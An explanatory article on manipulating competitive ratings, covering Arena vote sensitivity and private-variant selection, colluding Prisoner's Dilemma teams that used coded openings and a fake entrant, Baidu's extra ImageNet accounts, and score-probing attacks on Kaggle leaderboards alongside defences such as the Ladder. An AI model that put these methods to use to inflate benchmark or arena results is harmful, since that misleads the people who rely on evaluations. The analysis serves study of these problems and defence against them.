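# How ratings in open AI competitions are manipulated, and how they can be protected

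## How competitive ratings are computed and who can distort them

A competitive rating is a number that estimates how strong a competitor is from its results against others. Chess players have had ratings since the middle of the twentieth century, online games use them to match players of similar strength, and since 2023 they have become a common way to rank AI systems. In some open AI competitions, programs play a game against each other, or members of the public vote on which of two systems gave the better answer. A platform that ranks AI systems from these comparisons is called an arena. In other competitions, the organisers score each entry separately on a holdout set, which is test data whose answers the competitors cannot see.

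Submitters, the people or organisations that enter systems in a competition, usually gain prize money, customers or investors from a high ranking. This gives them a reason to raise a system's rating without improving the system. How they might do so depends on how the competition computes ratings.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

The best-known method is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for American chess players around 1960. Before a game, the difference between the two ratings gives each player an expected score:

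E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A is the player's own rating and B is the opponent's. Leaving draws aside, E is the player's chance of winning. After the game the player's rating changes by

K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K is a constant that the organisers choose, and it sets how fast ratings move.

When a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700, the exponent is 200/400, or 0.5. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.16, the weaker player's expected score is 1/4.16, or 0.24. If the weaker player wins and K is 32, they gain 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the opponent loses the same number. A loss would lower the weaker player's rating by only about 8 points. The system corrects itself through these unequal changes, so a player who wins 24 of 100 such games ends up with roughly the same rating.

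Elo updates ratings one game at a time, so recent results count for more than old ones. This suits people, who improve and decline, better than it suits a fixed AI model, whose first thousand games are as informative as its last thousand. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that a score updated this way never settles on the competitor's true strength, whereas a score fitted to all the games at once does, provided that a single true strength exists.

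The usual way to fit all the games at once is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor one strength. If two competitors have strengths a and b, the chance that the first beats the second is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the Elo curve in different units, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 Elo points. Unlike in Elo, a computer fits the strengths by searching for the set that makes all the recorded results, taken together, most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the analyst fixes one competitor at zero and measures the others relative to it. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) explains that shuffling the order of the games leaves the ranking mostly unchanged.

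In a joint fit, each competitor's rating depends on other competitors' games as well as its own. Suppose A beats B in three games out of four, B beats C in three out of four, and A and C never meet. The model multiplies the two odds of 3 to 1 to get 9 to 1, which gives A an estimated 90% chance of beating C. If B and C had split their four games instead, that estimate would be 75%, even though A's own results were the same. Competitors whose ratings are linked in this way form a rating pool.

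Michigan Engineering (2025) reported on a comparison of ranking systems in which Elo rankings depended heavily on the user's settings. Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and could otherwise place a new model too high. Glicko, a system derived from Elo and common in esports, gave the most consistent results.

### Why close competitors swap places

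A Bradley-Terry fit can also be used to estimate how uncertain each rating is. Each comparison adds information in proportion to P × (1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that one competitor wins. An even match therefore adds 0.25, and a match with a nearly certain winner adds almost nothing. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) sums this quantity over all of a competitor's comparisons and uses the inverse of the sum as an approximate variance. For a model with 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the sum is 250, which gives a standard error of about 11 Elo points and a 95% confidence interval (a range that would cover the true strength in about 95 of 100 repetitions) of about 22 points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes.

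If one model at the top of a ranking is truly 5 points stronger than another, voters with a preference will favour it about 50.7% of the time. With 1,000 votes each, the weaker model would finish ahead more than one time in three by chance.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured how thin such margins can be. In a public set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena for AI models, reversing three votes or deleting five was enough to change which model came first. Their algorithm chose those votes using the whole dataset, and random changes barely affected the overall order. Putting the overtaking model ahead by more than the confidence intervals took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. A first place within the margin of error is therefore much easier to change than a clear lead.

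### How Chatbot Arena works

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, run by the research collective LMSYS. It moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In 2025 the team formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., with LMArena as its brand, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The platform has been called Arena since January 2026.

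On Arena, a user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site shows which models they were only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, describes these as anonymous, randomized battles. According to Arena's *FAQ*, users can also pick two named models to compare, but those votes do not affect the ranking, and there is no limit on how many votes one person may cast.

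Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, though many people still call its scores Elo ratings. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking, and typically gets more. Since November 2025, Arena has shown each model's raw rank and rank spread beside its score. The raw rank has no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places the model could hold given all models' confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Two models whose spreads overlap count as tied.

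Most readers probably look at the raw rank, and a lot of money is now tied to it. Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard. In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that the company was selling evaluation services at an annual rate of more than $100 million and had over 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put in another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

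People also bet on the ranking through Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets that sell contracts on which model or company will lead Arena's text leaderboard on a given day. According to DeFi Rate, Polymarket's rules for December 31, 2026 break a tie in rank by unrounded score, then by alphabetical order. A fraction of a point, far inside the margin of error, can therefore decide who gets paid. Struct, which tracks such markets, counted 2,909 traders and about $1 million in volume on a single contract about whether Elon Musk's xAI would lead at the end of January 2026. Some of the people with money at stake can also vote on Arena.

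### What a rating takes for granted

The arithmetic above turns results into strengths only if the entries are independent of each other, both sides are trying to win, the opponents and prompts are representative of those the rating is supposed to cover, and the record includes all the results, good and bad. Each kind of manipulation breaks at least one of these assumptions.

Entries or accounts are not independent when one party controls several that look unrelated. These are called sybil entries, after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one attacker poses as many users. Sybil entries that are identical or nearly identical systems are clones. Because every score contains some luck, a party with ten equally strong entries is more likely to get a lucky first place than a party with one. The party can also use extra entries to help a favoured one, and under some ranking rules,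 such as the Borda count, which awards points for places, clones can change the order of other people's systems.

In a collusive match, one side helps the other instead of trying to win. Elo is vulnerable to this because the winner's points come directly from the loser, and the formula treats a deliberate loss like any other. If the 1700-rated player in the earlier example deliberately loses five games in a row to the 1500-rated player, their ratings become about 1596 and 1604, which puts the weaker player ahead.

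Representativeness is harder to define, since somebody has to decide what the sample should represent. Opponent-specific tuning means building a system to beat particular known opponents rather than to play well in general. It works best when wins form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no single rating per player can describe all three pairings, and a submitter who knows that many opponents are like B can enter A. On an arena decided by votes, the sample also includes the prompts and the voters. A submitter can tune a model to the style those voters like, and voters can rig the vote by voting to move a chosen model's rank regardless of the quality of its answers. LMArena has argued that anonymous battles, changing prompts and a rotating crowd reduce bias. They probably do, but voters still choose whether to take part and how often.

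The last assumption fails when somebody chooses which results the public sees. A lab can test private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that run on the arena under code names, and it does not have to publish their scores. If it tests several and releases the one with the highest score, that score will on average be too high, even if every vote is honest, because the highest score tends to reflect luck as well as quality.

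### Submitters, voters and operators

Submitters choose what to enter, how many versions to submit, what to tune them for and, often, when a test stops. In a game, they also control how their program plays, so they can arrange collusive matches. An ordinary voter has none of these powers but can choose the prompt, guess which model wrote which answer, and vote repeatedly.

The operators of an arena have more influence than either group. They decide which models meet and how often, which votes to discard, which models to retire and what to publish. Arena's policy limits some of this discretion. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, at least 20% of battles must be between public models only, and retired models go on a public list. The company weights the votes to make up for uneven pairing, but this does not correct for insincere votes. LMArena released the ranking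 code so that others can run it. Arena's claim that anyone can audit the leaderboard with its released data is true of the arithmetic, but outsiders cannot check the whole record for suspicious voting because the company releases only a fraction of the votes. Arena also earns part of its money from the labs it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not in itself evidence that anyone has bought a place.

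Much of what can distort a rating does not involve fraud, which means deceiving the organisers or breaking their rules. Examples of fraud include posing as several independent entrants and losing on purpose where the rules require an honest game. To prevent one form of deception, Arena requires a lab that wants a score published based on an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ.

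Arena's policy expressly allows labs to test many private variants. In answer to critics, Arena wrote that any provider can submit as many public and private variants as it likes, as long as there is capacity. The company also shares conversation data from these tests with the labs to help them improve their models, so it is itself helping them tune, to some extent, to the arena's users. When a lab later releases a model that it tested in private, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in, which should reduce the effect of luck. The abstract of the critics' paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, describes "biased Arena scores due to selective disclosure", a bias that can arise even if every lab follows the rules.

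## Teams of colluding programs in the 2004 and 2005 Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

In 2004, researchers at the University of Southampton won a competition between computer programs by making some of their entries deliberately lose to others. The rules allowed this. The competition ranked programs by total points rather than by a rating, but like ratings, its rankings depended on the assumptions that entries are independent and that each one is trying to win. The case is unusually well documented because the Southampton team and a rival team from Austria both published their methods afterwards.

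The tournaments used the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But over many rounds, each player can respond to the other's earlier moves, and two players who keep cooperating score three times as much as two who keep defecting.

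The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of this game in the 1980s. A simple program called tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham and his colleagues Paul Darwen and Xin Yao ran the competition again in 2004 and 2005 to mark its twentieth anniversary.

*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), by the Southampton team, describes two changes the organisers made to Axelrod's format. Some leagues added noise, which occasionally reversed a program's chosen move. Researchers could also enter more than one program each, which Axelrod had not allowed. Every program still played every other program and a copy of itself, in games of about 200 rounds, and the highest total score won.

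### How losing on purpose wins a tournament

A colluding team consists of a leader and its helpers, which much of the literature calls a master and slaves. When a helper meets the leader, the helper cooperates and the leader defects in every round. Over 200 rounds, the leader earns 1,000 points, or 5 per round, and the helper earns none. Two programs that cooperate throughout earn 600 points each.

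Helpers also lower the scores of programs outside the team. A helper defects in every round against an outsider, which can score at most about 200 points by defecting as well. Tit-for-tat scores 199 because it cooperates in the first round before it starts to defect. Each helper therefore gives the leader about 800 points more than it gives any rival.

With that much help, the leader itself need not play well. The Austrian team, Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how many helpers a mediocre leader needs. Suppose the leader averages B points a round against outsiders and the best honest program averages A. With the tournament's payoffs, the leader comes out ahead when helpers make up more than this share of the field:

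(A − B) / (A − B + 4)

The 4 is the difference between the 5 points a helper gives the leader in each round and the 1 point it gives a rival. If A is 3 and B is 2.9, helpers need to make up only 2.4% of the field. If B is 2, they need to make up 20%. The formula ignores the few rounds that programs spend identifying each other and assumes that no other team is colluding.

In the 2004 league without noise, Southampton's programs took the top three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. GRIM, a standard program that cooperates until its opponent first defects and then defects for the rest of the game, came fourth with 100,611. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reports that many other Southampton programs finished at the bottom of the table. Nick Jennings, who led the team, told Grossman that about 20 programs would have been enough, far fewer than they had entered.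 The prize was a plaque and $50.

Sources disagree about the size of both the field and the Southampton team. Grossman and the Austrian team of Slany and Kienreich, the two sources closest to the event, give 223 entries, while *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) gives 233. Both Grossman and the meta-analysis say that Southampton entered 60 programs. Rogers and colleagues, who wrote the programs and are the better authority on them, describe four teams of 28, or 112 in total. Slany and Kienreich also give 112. If 112 of the 223 entries were Southampton's, one laboratory supplied slightly more than half of the field. Slany and Kienreich found this suspicious at first but later decided that it was probably a coincidence.

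The large number of helpers also affected the order of the honest programs. GRIM does well against opponents that always defect, because it stops cooperating after a single defection. The Austrians' honest entry, OmegaTitForTat, is a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates again in case a run of defections began by accident. It only lost points by doing this against helpers. It finished 7 points behind GRIM, which had also played 0.92% more games on average. Slany and Kienreich estimate that their program would have finished ahead if both had played the same number of games.

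### Whether the winners broke a rule

The colluding teams did not break the rules. The organisers had explicitly invited multiple entries, and Slany and Kienreich write that the call for entries expressly allowed cooperating programs. Kendall told Grossman that nothing in the rules excluded the strategy. The University of Southampton's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), openly described the programs as colluding.

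Critics objected mainly to what people took the victory to mean. Glynatsi and Knight quote the view that the strategy "violates the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma", in which the two prisoners cannot communicate. In the comments on Crooked Timber's *Iterated PD* (2004), John Quiggin pointed out that the team had "won" only because the competition rewarded the highest individual score, and that its average score was apparently low. The payoffs are consistent with this, since a leader and a helper together earn 5 points a round, while two cooperating programs earn 6. A team trying to maximize its total score would not have used helpers this way.

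Kendall conceded that multiple entries made it hard to tell whether the Southampton strategy would have beaten tit-for-tat in Axelrod's original tournament. The strategy could not have worked there as designed, because a leader without helpers can only play its default strategy, which for the winning leader was tit-for-tat.

### How the programs identified each other

The programs could not exchange messages, so the Southampton team used their moves as a code. Each program began every game with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections and compared its opponent's opening moves with the team's agreed sequences. If the moves matched, the program played its role as leader or helper. Otherwise, a helper defected for the rest of the game, while the leader cooperated twice and then played tit-for-tat.

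The leader and the helpers had different codes. A rival that learned the helpers' code would have gained little, because a helper started to defect against any apparent helper that did not cooperate. Only the leader's code was worth stealing, and a rival had almost no chance to learn it because each pair of programs met only once.

The length of the code is a compromise. A short code leaves more rounds for transferring points, but unrelated programs are more likely to play it by accident. A code of L moves has 2^L possible versions, and the team uses two of them, so on average the chance that an outsider's opening matches neither is

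1 − 2 / 2^L

This is 75% for three moves and 98% for seven. In simulations without noise, Rogers and colleagues found that the leader did best with a code of about seven moves, whatever the size of the team or the field. Shorter codes caused many false matches, and longer ones wasted rounds.

Noise makes long codes much less reliable. If each move has a 10% chance of coming out wrong, two members of a team identify each other only if both play their whole code correctly, which happens with probability

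0.9^(2L)

With seven moves that is only 23%, and with three moves it is 53%. Three was the best length in the noisy simulations, even though a quarter of outsiders would then match one of the codes by chance.

The team solved this problem with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over unreliable connections. They add redundant moves so that the receiver can reconstruct the message even if some moves are wrong. In 2004 the Southampton programs used a Hamming code, which encodes a four-move message in seven moves and can correct one error. This raised the chance of mutual identification to 72%. In 2005 they used a BCH code, which encodes a five-move message in 15 moves and can correct three errors. This raised the chance to 89% and reduced false matches to about 6%. The longer opening took 15 of the 200 rounds, but the leader still scored higher with it than with any of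 the alternatives.

The Austrian team's leader, the Godfather, and its helpers, the Hitmen, instead repeated a three-move exchange throughout the game. The Godfather cooperated once, the Hitman defected once, and the Godfather used its next two moves to signal whether the next exchange would come 8, 15, 19 or 26 rounds later. A rival that matched the first exchange by accident would almost certainly fail a later one. The Godfather lost 5 to 9 points in each exchange, or about 80 of a possible 1,000 in an average game.

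### Teams in simulated tournaments

Rogers and colleagues also measured how small a team could be and still win. They added teams of two to five programs, including a leader, to a field of 18 well-known strategies. The leader played tit-for-tat against programs outside the team. Without a team, tit-for-tat ranked only sixth in that field when there was noise. With four helpers, the leader averaged 2.57 points a round, while the best outsider averaged 2.22.

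They then tried three formats that other researchers had proposed as a defence. In the ecological format, the organisers repeat the tournament, and programs with high scores get more copies in the next one. In the other two, they remove one program after each tournament, either the one with the lowest score so far ("remove worst overall") or the lowest score in the latest tournament ("remove worst"). All three should eliminate helpers that give their points away, leaving the leader without support. The table shows how often a member of the team won.

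| Programs in the team | Standard format, no noise | Standard format, 10% noise | Ecological, 10% noise | Remove worst overall, 10% noise | Remove worst, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 48% | 61% | 77% | 46% |
| 3 | 36% | 86% | 77% | 100% | 49% |
| 4 | 83% | 92% | 88% | 100% | 51% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% | 94% | 100% | 55% |

The exact percentages are open to some doubt because two versions of the work differ. For a team of three without noise, the earlier version, *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2006), gives 3.4%, while the later one gives 36%. In both versions, four programs were enough to win most of the time.

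Noise helped the teams because it hurt their opponents more. Two retaliating programs that aren't colluding can fall into a long series of defections after one accidental move. Helpers that have identified each other keep cooperating after such a move, and they gained more from this than they lost to the leader. In the team of five, the four helpers finished in second to fifth place, so removing the weakest programs mostly removed outsiders. Ranking teams by their average score would not have stopped them either, because teams of three or more programs had a higher average than the best outsider's score.

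The "remove worst" format reduced the teams' success, but mainly by adding luck, since each removal depended on a single noisy tournament. A team of five still won 55% of the time, while the next most successful program won 20%.

These formats work better without noise. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier study that found all three moderately effective in that case. *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), a blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains why helpers should disappear when programs have to survive on their own scores. A program that used the code to identify leaders, defected against them, and played tit-for-tat with everyone else would do better than a helper. Once the helpers had gone, the leaders would lose their advantage.

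Li, Li and colleagues (2018) agree in *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Southampton's helpers would die out in this way, but they designed a team that replaces the helpers it loses. All members of the team start as leaders, and in each generation every leader has a 70% chance of turning into a helper. Programs play only their neighbours on a grid, and the highest scorer in a neighbourhood takes over the square. Starting from 20% of the grid, the team drove out tit-for-tat and five other strategies in separate simulations. Elimination therefore protects a competition only if teams cannot replace lost helpers.

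### The Austrian teams and the invented entrant

Slany and Kienreich had expected to win in 2004. Slany had entered a leader and helpers in a competition in 1988, and this time the pair submitted several teams. The largest, EmperorAndHisClones, had 11,110 helpers, each numbered because the submission procedure required unique names. The organisers admitted one of them. The pair had asked by email beforehand and understood Kendall's reply to mean that large groups were welcome, so the decision still perplexed them when they wrote their paper.

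They also recalculated the 2004 result to show what more helpers would have done for ADEPT, as they called their Godfather that year:

| Program | Actual score | With 100 more clones | With 10,000 more clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEPT | 96,291 | 196,291 | 10,096,291 |
| Best Southampton leader | 117,057 | 137,057 | 2,117,057 |
| GRIM | 100,611 | 120,611 | 2,100,611 |

The pair calculated these figures without running a new tournament. For each extra clone, they added 1,000 points to their own leader and 200 to every outsider, ignoring the points lost to the code. On these assumptions, ADEPT would have needed only 26 more clones to overtake Southampton, close to Jennings's estimate that about 20 helpers were enough. The calculation shows how strongly the result depended on the number of entries the organisers accepted. It does not show that the Austrian programs were better, since Southampton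 could also have submitted more.

Slany and Kienreich used another of their teams, StealthCollusion, to test whether the organisers would notice collusion between seemingly unrelated entrants. They invented a Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, and sent his entry from a free Romanian email account, with deliberate spelling mistakes and untidy formatting to make it look authentic. Ionescu's programs, a leader called LORD and a helper called PEON, colluded with the Austrians' other programs. Writing as Ionescu, the pair asked the organisers to copy PEON as often as possible, but the organisers accepted only one copy. As far as the pair could tell, nobody noticed the connection. They had prepared more invented entrants but did not use them because they believed the organisers would allow large teams openly.

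Southampton openly entered several programs that colluded, which the rules allowed. The people behind the Ionescu entry deceived the organisers, so it was a fraud in the sense used earlier, even though they later disclosed it themselves. The deception had little effect in 2004, but in the 2005 league without noise, LORD came fifth out of 192 programs, again apparently without detection.

For 2005, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, the number Jennings had publicly called sufficient, but teams still won. The Austrian Godfather won the league without noise, where different teams held three of the top four places. Southampton won the noisy league again, 5% ahead of the runner-up, which also led a team.

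### Whether organisers can detect collusion

Slany and Kienreich argue that collusion is hard to detect in practice and that detecting it in general is undecidable, which means that no computer program can give the right answer in every case. Their proof considers pairs of programs that each print a sequence of moves. For given numbers i and j, it defines two programs as colluding if, after the first i moves, one prints j defections in a row while the other prints j cooperations. The first i moves represent the code, and the next j represent the transfer of points.

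The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Given any program M, Slany and Kienreich construct two players. The first runs M and, only if M stops, prints one cooperation followed by one defection. The second prints two cooperations. With i and j both set to 1, the two players count as colluding exactly when M stops. A perfect collusion detector could therefore determine whether any program stops, so no such detector can exist.

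The proof is valid, but it concerns predictions about arbitrary programs with no time limit. A tournament game has about 200 rounds, and the organisers can set a time limit for each move, so a player that is still waiting for M to stop misses its deadline. After the game, a computer can check the 200 or so recorded pairs of moves for the pattern almost instantly.

The record does not show why the moves occurred. Under the formal definition, a program that always defects and one that always cooperates are colluding, even if their authors have never heard of each other. Slany and Kienreich accept this, and write that formal methods alone cannot settle what counts as collusion. The undecidability proof does not address the practical difficulty of distinguishing an arrangement from a coincidence.

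In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Au (2006) used only the results of the 2005 noisy league, which had 165 programs, to pick out three teams, each with one leader and 19 helpers. Two of the leaders earned more than 600 points a game from some of their helpers, which is more than mutual cooperation can produce. Programs outside the teams averaged about 260 points against helpers, compared with about 530 against many other programs.

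Au then recalculated the averages after removing equal numbers of randomly chosen helpers from each team. For each helper removed per team, his own best program gained about 3.9 points, while the Southampton leader gained only 0.33. His program moved into first place once he had removed nine helpers from each team. A limit of about ten programs per entrant, instead of 20, might therefore have changed the winner.

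Au had a stake in this result because he had entered 20 programs, the best of which came third. To check that they were not acting as helpers, he removed most of them in the same way. The scores of most other leading programs fell, which suggests that his entries had been cooperating with other participants' programs. His task was also easier than the organisers' would have been with StealthCollusion, because each team's programs were listed under one participant's name.

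Large transfers of points leave clear traces of this kind, but small ones may not. OmegaTitForTat finished 7 points behind GRIM in 2004. It would have finished ahead if opponents had cooperated in two more of the rounds in which it defected, giving it 5 points instead of 1 each time. Nobody could tell whether the opponents had cooperated in those rounds to help it or by mistake.

### The one-entry league

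In 2005 the organisers also held a league in which each team could enter only one program. A program called APavlov won it, with OmegaTitForTat 1.2% behind. Because the margin was so small, Slany and Kienreich examined the results closely and noticed that three entries had scored less than a program that moved at random. When they compared individual games, two of the three, TCO3 and ALT, seemed to be helping the winner. After a regular opening sequence, both cooperated in every round while APavlov defected. TCO3 did not do this against tit-for-tat. A helper with a recognition code would behave this way, and APavlov's author, Jiawei Li, had entered a team of 20 programs in the noisy league.

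But TCO3 and ALT did the same for OmegaTitForTat, and its authors knew that they had made no arrangement with anyone. They concluded that the suspicion was most likely mistaken. Both leading programs varied their moves to recover from accidental defections, and those variations happened to trigger a weakness in the two losing programs. Li and colleagues, who include APavlov's author and Kendall, later wrote that APavlov won by using rules to identify its opponent. Finding and exploiting a weak opponent is ordinary skill. The investigators cleared the suspects by comparing them with a program they knew to be independent. An organiser could make the same comparison by entering some programs of its own.

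A one-entry rule stops anyone from openly entering a team of programs, but hidden teams can still get in unless the organisers know who is behind each entry. Even one hidden helper could have decided this league. A cooperative program can earn about 30,000 points from 50 games, so APavlov's lead was probably no more than about 360 points, less than half of what one helper can add to a score. The organisers had already missed one invented student, and even checking identities might not have been enough. Slany taught 750 computer science students a year, and he and Kienreich pointed out that a teacher in that position could, in theory, persuade real people to submit the helpers.

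## Extra accounts and repeated submissions on ImageNet and Kaggle

Hidden accounts can also help in competitions where organisers score each entry separately on a holdout set. A helper account can't give away points in these competitions, but it brings its own allowance of submissions, and each returned score contains a little information about the hidden answers. In 2015, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to get around the submission limit of ImageNet, then the best-known test of image recognition.

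### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

The ImageNet challenge asked programs to name the objects in photographs. The organisers kept the correct labels of the test photographs secret, and research groups could upload predictions to their server for scoring at most twice a week. According to the organisers' statement (ImageNet, 2015), the Baidu team made at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit allowed about 48 over the whole period.

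The leading groups were close at the time. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft.

The organisers noticed the irregularities on May 14. They did not name the team in their first notice on the ImageNet website, but did in a June update. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it to stay out of the challenge and off the server for 12 months. Many accounts call this a ban, although the organisers worded it as a request. The request covered all the challenge's tasks because they shared some data.

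Ren Wu apologised on the team's behalf for what he called a mistake and said that the team had added a note to its paper. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, by dswalter, reports that the team later replaced the online paper with a withdrawn version. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu dismissed Wu after an internal inquiry, and that he then denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless". He may have thought the limit applied to each account, which would have allowed 30 accounts to make 60 submissions a week, but the organisers applied it to the whole team.

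Their statement gives two reasons why extra submissions help even when nobody has seen the labels. A team can submit many slightly different versions and report the best, just as a lab can choose the best of several private variants on an arena. The team can also use the scores to decide which methods to develop further.

Picking the best version probably gained Baidu little. The test set had 100,000 photographs, so at an error rate near 4.6% each score has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good, unrelated entries would on average look about 0.18 points better than it is, and the best of 48 about 0.15 points. One team's entries make mostly the same mistakes, which reduces both figures. Lucky scores therefore cannot explain all of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google, and exceeding the limit added very little to this effect. Using the scores to guide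 development could help much more, because each submission can build on what the team learned from earlier ones.

### How random answers can climb a leaderboard

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how much a submitter can gain from scores alone, without any model. Their attack applies to a test with yes-or-no labels and has three steps:

1. Submit many sets of random answers and record their scores.
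2. Keep the sets that score at least half. Blum and Hardt discard the rest, but an attacker can also invert them, changing every yes to no and every no to yes, so that 49.6% correct becomes 50.4%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among these sets, and submit the result.

Suppose there are 10,000 hidden binary labels and the attacker makes 400 random submissions. Each gets about 5,000 labels right, with a standard deviation of 50. The attacker then flips every answer in the submissions that scored below 50%, which raises the average across all 400 to about 5,040 right answers, or 50.4%. For any one label, the correct answer therefore gets an average of 201.6 of the 400 votes. This is only 1.6 more than an even split, and the standard deviation of the count is 10, but the majority is still right about 56% of the time.

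The attacker has gained roughly 6 percentage points on these labels without learning anything about the task. For k submissions and n labels, the gain is approximately

√(k / n) / π

as long as k is much smaller than n. Making four times as many submissions doubles it. Discarding the unlucky sets, as Blum and Hardt do, leaves about 200 and gives a gain of about 4.5 points.

The attack does not improve accuracy on new data, because the votes there are still random. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which were used for the leaderboard. Under ordinary scoring, the attack strongly inflated the leaderboard score, but its final answers did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

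At two submissions a week per account, 400 submissions would take almost four years with one account but less than seven weeks with 30. Rounding the scores offers little protection unless the steps are larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 10,000 labels, that is one percentage point. Kaggle, the largest platform for machine-learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places at the time.

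An accuracy of 56% on yes-or-no questions is too low to win a competition, but a submitter who starts from a good model can exploit the scores in the same way, by keeping whichever small changes raise them. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition in particle physics with nearly 2,000 participants, in which Lubos Motl's team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but came eighth on the data that decided the result.

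Some scoring rules, such as log loss, reveal much more. Log loss penalises an entry more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the correct answer. A submitter can choose probabilities for a few test examples so that every possible combination of correct answers would produce a different score, then use the returned score to identify the right combination. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill used this method in the first stage of a Kaggle cancer-screening competition, reaching a perfect score and fourth place among 848 contestants without downloading the training data.

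### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to give a submitter less information to exploit. The organisers choose a margin, and the algorithm treats each submission as follows:

1. It computes the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the team's best published error rate by more than the margin, it publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
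3. Otherwise, it repeats the old rate.

If the margin is 1 percentage point and the published error rate is 25%, a submission with an error rate of 24.5% doesn't change the published rate, but one with 23.7% lowers it to 24%. The submitter doesn't find out whether an unsuccessful submission was slightly better or much worse than the previous best.

This stops the random-answer attack because each published improvement makes the next one less likely. The number of improvements grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. More generally, an error rate can fall by a whole margin only a limited number of times, so there are relatively few sequences of scores a submitter could ever see. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, with high probability and a suitable margin, the gap between the published error rate and the true error rate of the team's best submission is at most of the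 order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

whatever strategy the submitter uses. Under ordinary scoring, the gap can grow with √(k / n). They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. For 10,000 labels and 400 submissions, its formula gives a bound of about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin, while the random-answer attack gains only 6 points under ordinary scoring. With 10,000 submissions, the attack would gain about 29 points, but the Ladder's bound would rise only to about 17. The guarantee is therefore most useful against very large numbers of submissions.

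The algorithm does better in practice than the bound suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin from the number of questions on which the new submission and the previous best differ. If exactly one of the two is right on 400 of 10,000 questions, the new one must beat the previous best by more than 20 questions. In their simulation, this version kept the inflation within what chance would produce, even though they had adapted the attack to it. They also recomputed the leaderboards of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had shown little overfitting, so this test could show only whether the Ladder would disturb an honest ranking.

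The simplest way to run the Ladder gives each team its own copy, which assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so a team with 30 accounts would require 30 times as much. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy for each place on the leaderboard instead, which removes the assumption. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

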